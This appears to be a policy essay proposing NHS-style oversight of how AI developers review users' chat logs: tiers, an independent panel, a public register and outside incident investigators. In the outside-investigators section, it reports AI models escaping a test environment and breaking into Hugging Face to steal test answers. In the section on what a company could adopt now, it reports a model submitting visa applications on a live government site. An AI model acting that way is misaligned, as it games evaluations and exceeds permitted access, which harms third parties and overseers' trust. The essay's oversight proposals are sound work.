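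In *Against an AI Privilege*, the American law professor Robbins opposes a legal privilege for AI conversations. He argues that existing privileges protect relationships with people who owe enforceable duties and can lose their licence, while an AI company can change its terms. He also expects a privilege to protect companies from scrutiny. If the woman sued over the wrong drug advice, she could probably choose to reveal her own chat, because a legal privilege normally belongs to the client. But she might be unable to obtain other users' chats showing that the model had made the same mistake hundreds of times.

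Supporters can reply that people who can't afford a lawyer or therapist shouldn't have less privacy than those who can. Robbins takes this point seriously, particularly for mental health, but would prefer laws that limit secondary use of sensitive chats, let companies keep them only briefly, and allow disclosure in emergencies under a judge's supervision. He would also add independent audits.

His proposal would protect the woman more than a privilege would. A privilege would stop her opponent in a lawsuit from using her chat, but it wouldn't stop the company from reading it or training on it. The debate about AI privilege is now also about reporting danger. *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets* (Newman, 2026) links it to a Canadian school shooting and a weapons raid in France. Medical confidentiality already lets a doctor warn the authorities about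 a dangerous patient, as in *W v Egdell*. A company could likewise owe its users confidentiality and still report a credible plan to kill someone.

### Commercial interests and the missing gate

A public hospital holds the woman's record to treat her, while a developer holds her chat as part of a business, although the NHS also deals with plenty of companies. A developer's employee who opened a thousand chats to look for drug errors might come back with a list of features that pharmacists would pay for. Because the chats would be the same for either purpose, only the employee's notes would show that the purpose had changed.

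A developer also has reasons not to look for errors. If it counts how often its model gives dangerous advice, the total may appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper. Hospitals face this temptation too, and the families in Shrewsbury waited years for a full review. But the NHS has outside investigators who can demand the records of a particular case to find out why care went wrong. The ICO can investigate a developer's use of personal data, but its job doesn't include working out why a model gives bad medical advice.

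The NHS also has a body that examines projects before they begin. Section 251 covers only medical purposes, so a developer couldn't use it to get approval to search logs for fraud or planned violence. Widening the list of purposes wouldn't be enough, because section 251 lifts a duty of confidentiality, and a company that doesn't accept that it owes this duty has no reason to apply. At present it can write its own assessment and start work. If courts or Parliament established the duty, developers would have a reason to want something like section 251.

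### When the review may harm the person reviewed

In a clinical audit, the reviewer checks whether staff did their job, and the patient has little to fear. But a safety review can lead to the user losing their account or being reported to the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the people who read the chats were discussing these outcomes.

A patient who tells a psychiatrist about violent thoughts may also face consequences, but the psychiatrist can ask what the patient meant. A reviewer at an AI company usually has only the text, and may mistake a novelist's research for a plan. The user therefore has a stronger reason than a patient whose records are audited to be told of the accusation and allowed to respond. Researchers who use the same chats also need to work somewhat separately from the staff who ban users, because otherwise someone who agrees to take part in a study may risk being investigated.

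People who misuse a chatbot would be the most likely to use an opt-out, so a company could refuse to exempt anyone from a scan for planned attacks. A patient who opts out of NHS research makes the study slightly less accurate, but usually isn't hiding anything that would endanger others.

A study of wrong drug advice is closer to NHS research. The woman could opt out and leave the result almost unchanged, since other people will have asked similar questions. The risk of attackers abusing one kind of opt-out doesn't justify a developer refusing all of them.

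### Where developers have the easier case

Some differences favour developers. The company that reviews a consumer chat is usually the one that received it, whereas the Royal Free gave its records to a separate company. In-house review creates fewer copies and gives fewer strangers access. This advantage shrinks if the developer sends flagged chats to a contractor. In-house reviewers are also less independent, because they work for the company whose product may be at fault.

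AI developers can also tell people in advance how their data will be used much more easily than the Royal Free could. The hospital would have had to trace former patients, many of whom had no reason to come back, whereas a chatbot company can show users a notice before they type. NHS England gives doctors a few plain sentences to say before they switch on an AI scribe, covering what it records, what the doctor will do with the notes and when the recording will be deleted. A developer could cover the same points in a short on-screen notice, but it would still have no way to tell the people whom users mention, such as a user's brother.

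Developers' most important advantage over hospitals is that many of their safety studies are about the model. Investigators who want to know why it approved a dangerous drug combination can repeat the question with an invented patient, changing one detail at a time to see when the answer changes. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice to find out which decision caused the harm. Developers therefore have less excuse than hospitals for using real people's records when a test would answer the question.

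But this doesn't apply to every review. A detector for suicidal users studies the user, and so does an investigation into a suspected attacker.

### Do users expect review, or hold back because of it?

Evidence of what people tell chatbots is easier to find than evidence of what they think happens to their messages afterwards. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026), which discusses a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, reports that stressed parents are especially likely to confide family struggles to AI assistants. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the subject. The finding also doesn't show whether these parents know that staff could read their messages and don't mind, or don't know at all.

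Robbins points out that users already disclose sensitive things without a legal privilege, and sees no empirical evidence that they need one to speak freely. This is a fair criticism of the case for a privilege, but the disclosures users have made don't show what they held back.

People's expectations may also be changing. In August, the Washington Post described a growing number of Americans whose private chats had become public in court, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026). Users who read such stories may become more careful, even if their own provider reviews very little.

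NHS England asks organisations that adopt scribes to monitor whether any groups of patients hesitate to seek care because they object to the technology. The woman who told campaigners in Tower Hamlets that she would keep things from her doctor had a similar reaction to a plan to collect GP records, but one person's statement can't show how common that reaction is.

A chatbot company could run a better test than the NHS can of whether review deters people from mentioning their health. It could give all new users its normal privacy information and show half of them, chosen at random, an extra notice explaining that software checks every message and that staff may read flagged ones. It could compare how often the two groups mention their health, using only totals. The comparison would use health data, so the company would need an Article 9 condition, probably the one for research. If the group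 with the extra notice mentioned their health much less, the company would have evidence that review deters people, and that many of its other users hadn't realised who might read their chats.

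## What would log review look like under NHS-style rules?

The procedure described here combines NHS practices with GDPR requirements. No law requires it as a whole, and most of its time limits are suggestions. It is meant for a consumer chatbot whose developer controls the logs.

The procedure divides safety review into four tiers, each with its own rules. A chat moves from one tier to another only when someone records a reason. An independent panel approves the rules and checks how staff apply them.

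| | Automated scan | Human reading | Incident investigation | Research or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find a short, published list of serious dangers | Decide whether someone needs help or the company must act | Find out why the model failed in a particular case | Answer one written question or build one named model |
| Who approves | The panel | The panel approves the rules, and a trained reviewer applies them | A senior person outside the product team, who informs the panel | The panel, for each project |
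| Who may read | Nobody | A small team, starting with an extract | Named investigators, without account details | Software, plus a few people who check a sample |
| Retention | No extra copy, or 30 days to detect attacks spread over many messages | 90 days, or until an appeal ends | Until the final report | Until the project's end date |
| Notice | A short message before the first chat | Afterwards, unless telling the user would endanger someone | If the wrong answer could have harmed the user | A public register and a message in the app |
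| Objection | Not for the gravest dangers | The user can limit reading to the gravest dangers | Yes, unless the company has compelling grounds | Yes, without giving a reason |
| End date | 12 months, unless the panel renews it | The reviewer closes each case | 90 days, unless the panel extends it | Fixed at the start, with a yearly review |

The panel's approval would be an extra requirement. It couldn't replace a lawful basis or an Article 9 condition, just as a hospital with section 251 approval must still comply with data protection law.

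### The evening of the Leeds chat

Before her first chat, the woman in Leeds sees a notice of two or three sentences explaining that software checks every message for a few serious dangers and that trained staff may read a chat if the software finds one. The notice links to the details. The Health Research Authority's guidance encourages the same layered approach for notices to patients.

When a user writes that she no longer wants to live, the detector flags her message. The chatbot gives her a helpline number and asks whether she wants a person to read the message. If she agrees, a reviewer sees a short extract without her name. If she says no, the company has few grounds under current law to open the chat unless her later messages suggest that she can no longer decide for herself.

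The panel would approve rules for emergencies in advance so that a reviewer could act immediately. Consulting the panel during an emergency would take too long, since even the Confidentiality Advisory Group's shorter route takes about three weeks. The reviewer would record why they opened the chat, how much they read and what they did, and a colleague would check the record the next working day. Every three months the panel would examine a random sample of these records and every case in which the company contacted the police or an ambulance.

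A later check can't undo a mistaken police visit, so a second reviewer should agree before the company calls the police, unless someone could die because of the delay.

The panel should also review decisions not to act. OpenAI's staff debated the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and the company's leaders decided that the police didn't need to know. With a panel, people outside the company would have examined that decision by the autumn, while there was still time to change it, although they might have agreed with it.

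### Finding out why the model was wrong

The reviewer also notices that the model approved a drug combination that looks dangerous. They send the investigators a short report listing the two drugs and the model's version and answer, but nothing about the user.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a similar division. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and developers would keep fuller records for investigators who ask for them. Investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and information about any tools the model used.

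The last two may explain the wrong drug advice without revealing anything about the woman. Perhaps the developer had updated the model the week before, or a web search had returned an outdated leaflet. Investigators should look there first, then repeat the question with an invented patient, and open her chat only if they still can't explain the error.

Ezell and colleagues would have developers store complete logs for an initial period by default, and extend that period if investigators need it. Consumer chatbots usually keep chats until the user deletes them, so this procedure adds only a way to preserve evidence. When investigators need her chat, the company makes a copy without her account details or her brother's name, and the original stays on its normal retention schedule. For business customers whose contracts forbid storage, Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may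 be impossible.

Agents require more records. If an agent had reordered the woman's prescription, investigators would need to know what gave it access to her pharmacy account. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends tracking authentication tokens, the digital keys that let an agent into such accounts. Logging a reference to the token would be safer than logging the token itself, which a thief who stole the log could use to get into her account.

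Once the investigators confirm the error, the company should tell her, as a hospital would under its duty of candour. The correction should appear inside her chatbot account, since other people may see an email about her medicines.

### Counting the errors and training on them

The developer's researchers now want to know how often the model makes this mistake, so they apply to the panel and explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work. UKHSA similarly expects applicants relying on section 251 to show they have ruled out all reasonable alternatives. The researchers have a good answer, because testing the model with invented questions can show that it makes the error but not how many users encounter it.

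If the panel approves the study, the public register might show:

- **Question:** how often does the model wrongly approve combining two medicines?
- **Data:** conversations from January to June 2027 that mention at least two medicines.
- **Readers:** software, and two pharmacists who check 100 chats without account details.
- **Opt-out:** open until 31 August 2027, before the analysis starts.
- **End date:** the researchers delete their working data by 31 March 2028.

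A register of log reviews would resemble the NHS register. The Health Research Authority's *Confidentiality Advisory Group registers* page explains that each entry summarises the activity and gives the approved identifiers, a contact and the next review date. The opt-out from a particular study should be easier to find than any general one. In March 2025, the Confidentiality Advisory Group told applicants to give their own opt-out more prominence than the national one.

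The company would have to apply separately to train a detector on the same chats, and again to train a general chatbot. Before training began, it would have to remove the chats of everyone who had opted out.

The panel would also control changes of purpose. Anthropic widened its use of flagged chats from detecting violations to "AI safety research" by rewriting its privacy policy. An NHS project can't widen its purpose at its yearly review, because IRAS's *'Section 251' Support* (2025) requires a separate formal amendment for any change. According to IRAS's *Maintaining your approvals*, applicants should also consider at each review whether they could reduce the amount of confidential information they use. A developer whose detector had improved might need fewer real chats.

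### Who sits on the panel, and who pays

The Confidentiality Advisory Group had 28 expert and lay volunteers, according to the Health Research Authority's *CAG Annual Report 2022/23*. Its lay members have the same role as its experts, according to Connected by Data's *Expert Advisory Panel*. A developer's panel could be smaller, because it would approve rules and projects and see only a sample of individual cases. It would need a clinician, a security specialist and a data protection lawyer. At least half its members should be lay people, perhaps including someone who lost an account because of a false alarm.

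A panel may be lenient with the company that pays it. The best-known example of this arrangement is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* reports that Meta has funded the board through 2028 by paying into an irrevocable trust. An article in the online journal Just Security finds that this hasn't compromised the board's independence, but considers the board vulnerable because Meta is still the only contributor. Meta can't take back the money it has already paid into the trust, but the board's members know that it doesn't have to pay again after 2028.

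Two of those members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies adopt irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, published reasons, and a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board's broader recommendations are advisory. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of more than 300 recommendations. That share is respectable, but it doesn't show whether Meta rejected the most burdensome ones. The panel's refusal of a research or training project that uses chat logs should therefore be binding.

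Several developers could pay into a shared fund so that no single company could defund the panel, but the panel would still depend on the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* about the organisations that test AI models, many of which he considers closely intertwined with the industry and with effective altruism charities. One of them, Transluce, accepts no funding that gives the funder editorial control. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic made up 38% of its revenue in 2025. This disclosure lets readers judge the risk, but the risk would remain unless the money came from elsewhere.

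### What the register should leave out

A public register could help people evade detection. If an entry listed the phrases that trigger a detector, someone planning an attack would avoid them. The public entry can name the danger, such as planned attacks on schools, without giving the detector's threshold or test examples, and the panel would see the full entry.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, favours getting actionable information "to the right sets of actors". Limiting who receives information is sensible when it describes a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but a company could use the same argument to hide an embarrassing project. The register should therefore list every project, even if only by title and date, and the panel should decide what to withhold. The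 panel should also publish its refusals, because people would soon become suspicious of a panel that never refused anything. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's minutes, for example, give its reasons for advising against an application.

### Investigators from outside the company

A panel that exists by agreement can't force a company to open its logs. Several recent proposals would give outside investigators more access, mostly in response to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

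METR then proposed that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations into the worst incidents. They would get complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves. A full investigation might take months, so a narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses and specify which data developers must preserve. Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, and EU rules didn't require an outside investigation even though OpenAI had notified the authorities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a further gap in the EU AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems to investigate incidents but not specifically to report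 their findings.

GovAI would also test "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Like the protection for NHS investigations, these arrangements are easier to justify for interviews than for logs.

These proposals are mainly about agents that misbehave, often during a company's own tests. A test transcript usually contains no users' secrets, so it is much easier to hand over than the Leeds chat. An outside investigator who needs users' chats should start with edited copies and record a reason for seeing more.

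*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless operators, regulators and accident investigators are separate, as they are in aviation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is an independent unit within the Department for Transport, and its chief inspector reports directly to the Secretary of State (AAIB, *About us*). The Automated Vehicles Bill, which became law in 2024, provided for similar investigations of incidents involving self-driving vehicles, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. A similar branch for AI could follow the same model. It probably wouldn't investigate one wrong answer about two medicines, but it might if thousands of people had received it.

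In the United States, Georgetown University's CSET has recommended reporting AI incidents to an independent body and sees a role for an investigative safety board. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, that a bill would create such a board for cyber and AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests a narrower regime, with compulsory reporting of threats to national security. That could cover a chatbot that helped someone build a weapon, but it would not help the woman in Leeds.

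### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can already study chats without the company's permission if users donate them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories this way after warning participants about the risk of a confidentiality breach. It also edited the prompts it quoted, for example by removing places that might show where someone lived. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, linked chat logs to survey answers through random identifiers and let only the research team see the raw data.

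Letting users donate their chats respects their choices and lets outsiders read the exact words, but researchers can't use donated chats to find an error that affects one chat in a million. For rare errors, they could send queries to the company and receive only counts, as OpenSAFELY's users do.

A more ambitious scheme would place independent evaluators inside the companies. More than 200 people signed an open letter calling for this in September, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. An embedded evaluator could check whether engineers' work matched the project on the register, and might catch discrepancies that a panel meeting once a month would miss. But the evaluator should have no more access to users' chats than an employee doing the same job.

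### What a company could adopt now, and what needs a law

A developer could adopt most of this procedure without new legislation. It could separate the four tiers, log every time someone opens a chat, and delete the detector's scores along with the chats they describe. It could also publish a register and sign a contract that makes the panel's refusals binding. Publishing the rules would probably give them some legal force. If a company told users that only named investigators would read their chats and then let its product team read them too, it would struggle to convince the ICO that it had been transparent.

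The company could still rewrite the rules a year later. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a voluntary body to examine who actually controls frontier AI. Its members would include specialists in AI safety, public health and law, and its power would be "not to stop, but to make going ahead without an answer visible". If no laboratory or fund took part within two years, it would announce this and dissolve. That design is honest, but the companies that most need scrutiny are probably the least likely to join.

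Governments have started to ask AI developers for more disclosure. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but that the detailed practices US agencies published the following week were voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. The UK had no effective system for reporting AI incidents and no frontier AI law in early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already called the lack of incident reporting a "concerning gap" in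 the government's plans.

Some parts of the procedure would work properly only with legislation:

- a power for outside investigators to demand logs, with protection for what staff tell them;
- a rule that developers need approval before they use identifiable chats for research or training;
- a levy on developers, so that the panel doesn't depend on their goodwill;
- an Article 9 condition for finding adults who may be in danger, with a duty to offer them help.

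The last of these is the most urgent, because a company could follow every step described here and still have no clear legal condition for the scan that found the woman's message. Parliament could add one to Schedule 1 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, and a new EU or national law could provide one in the EU.
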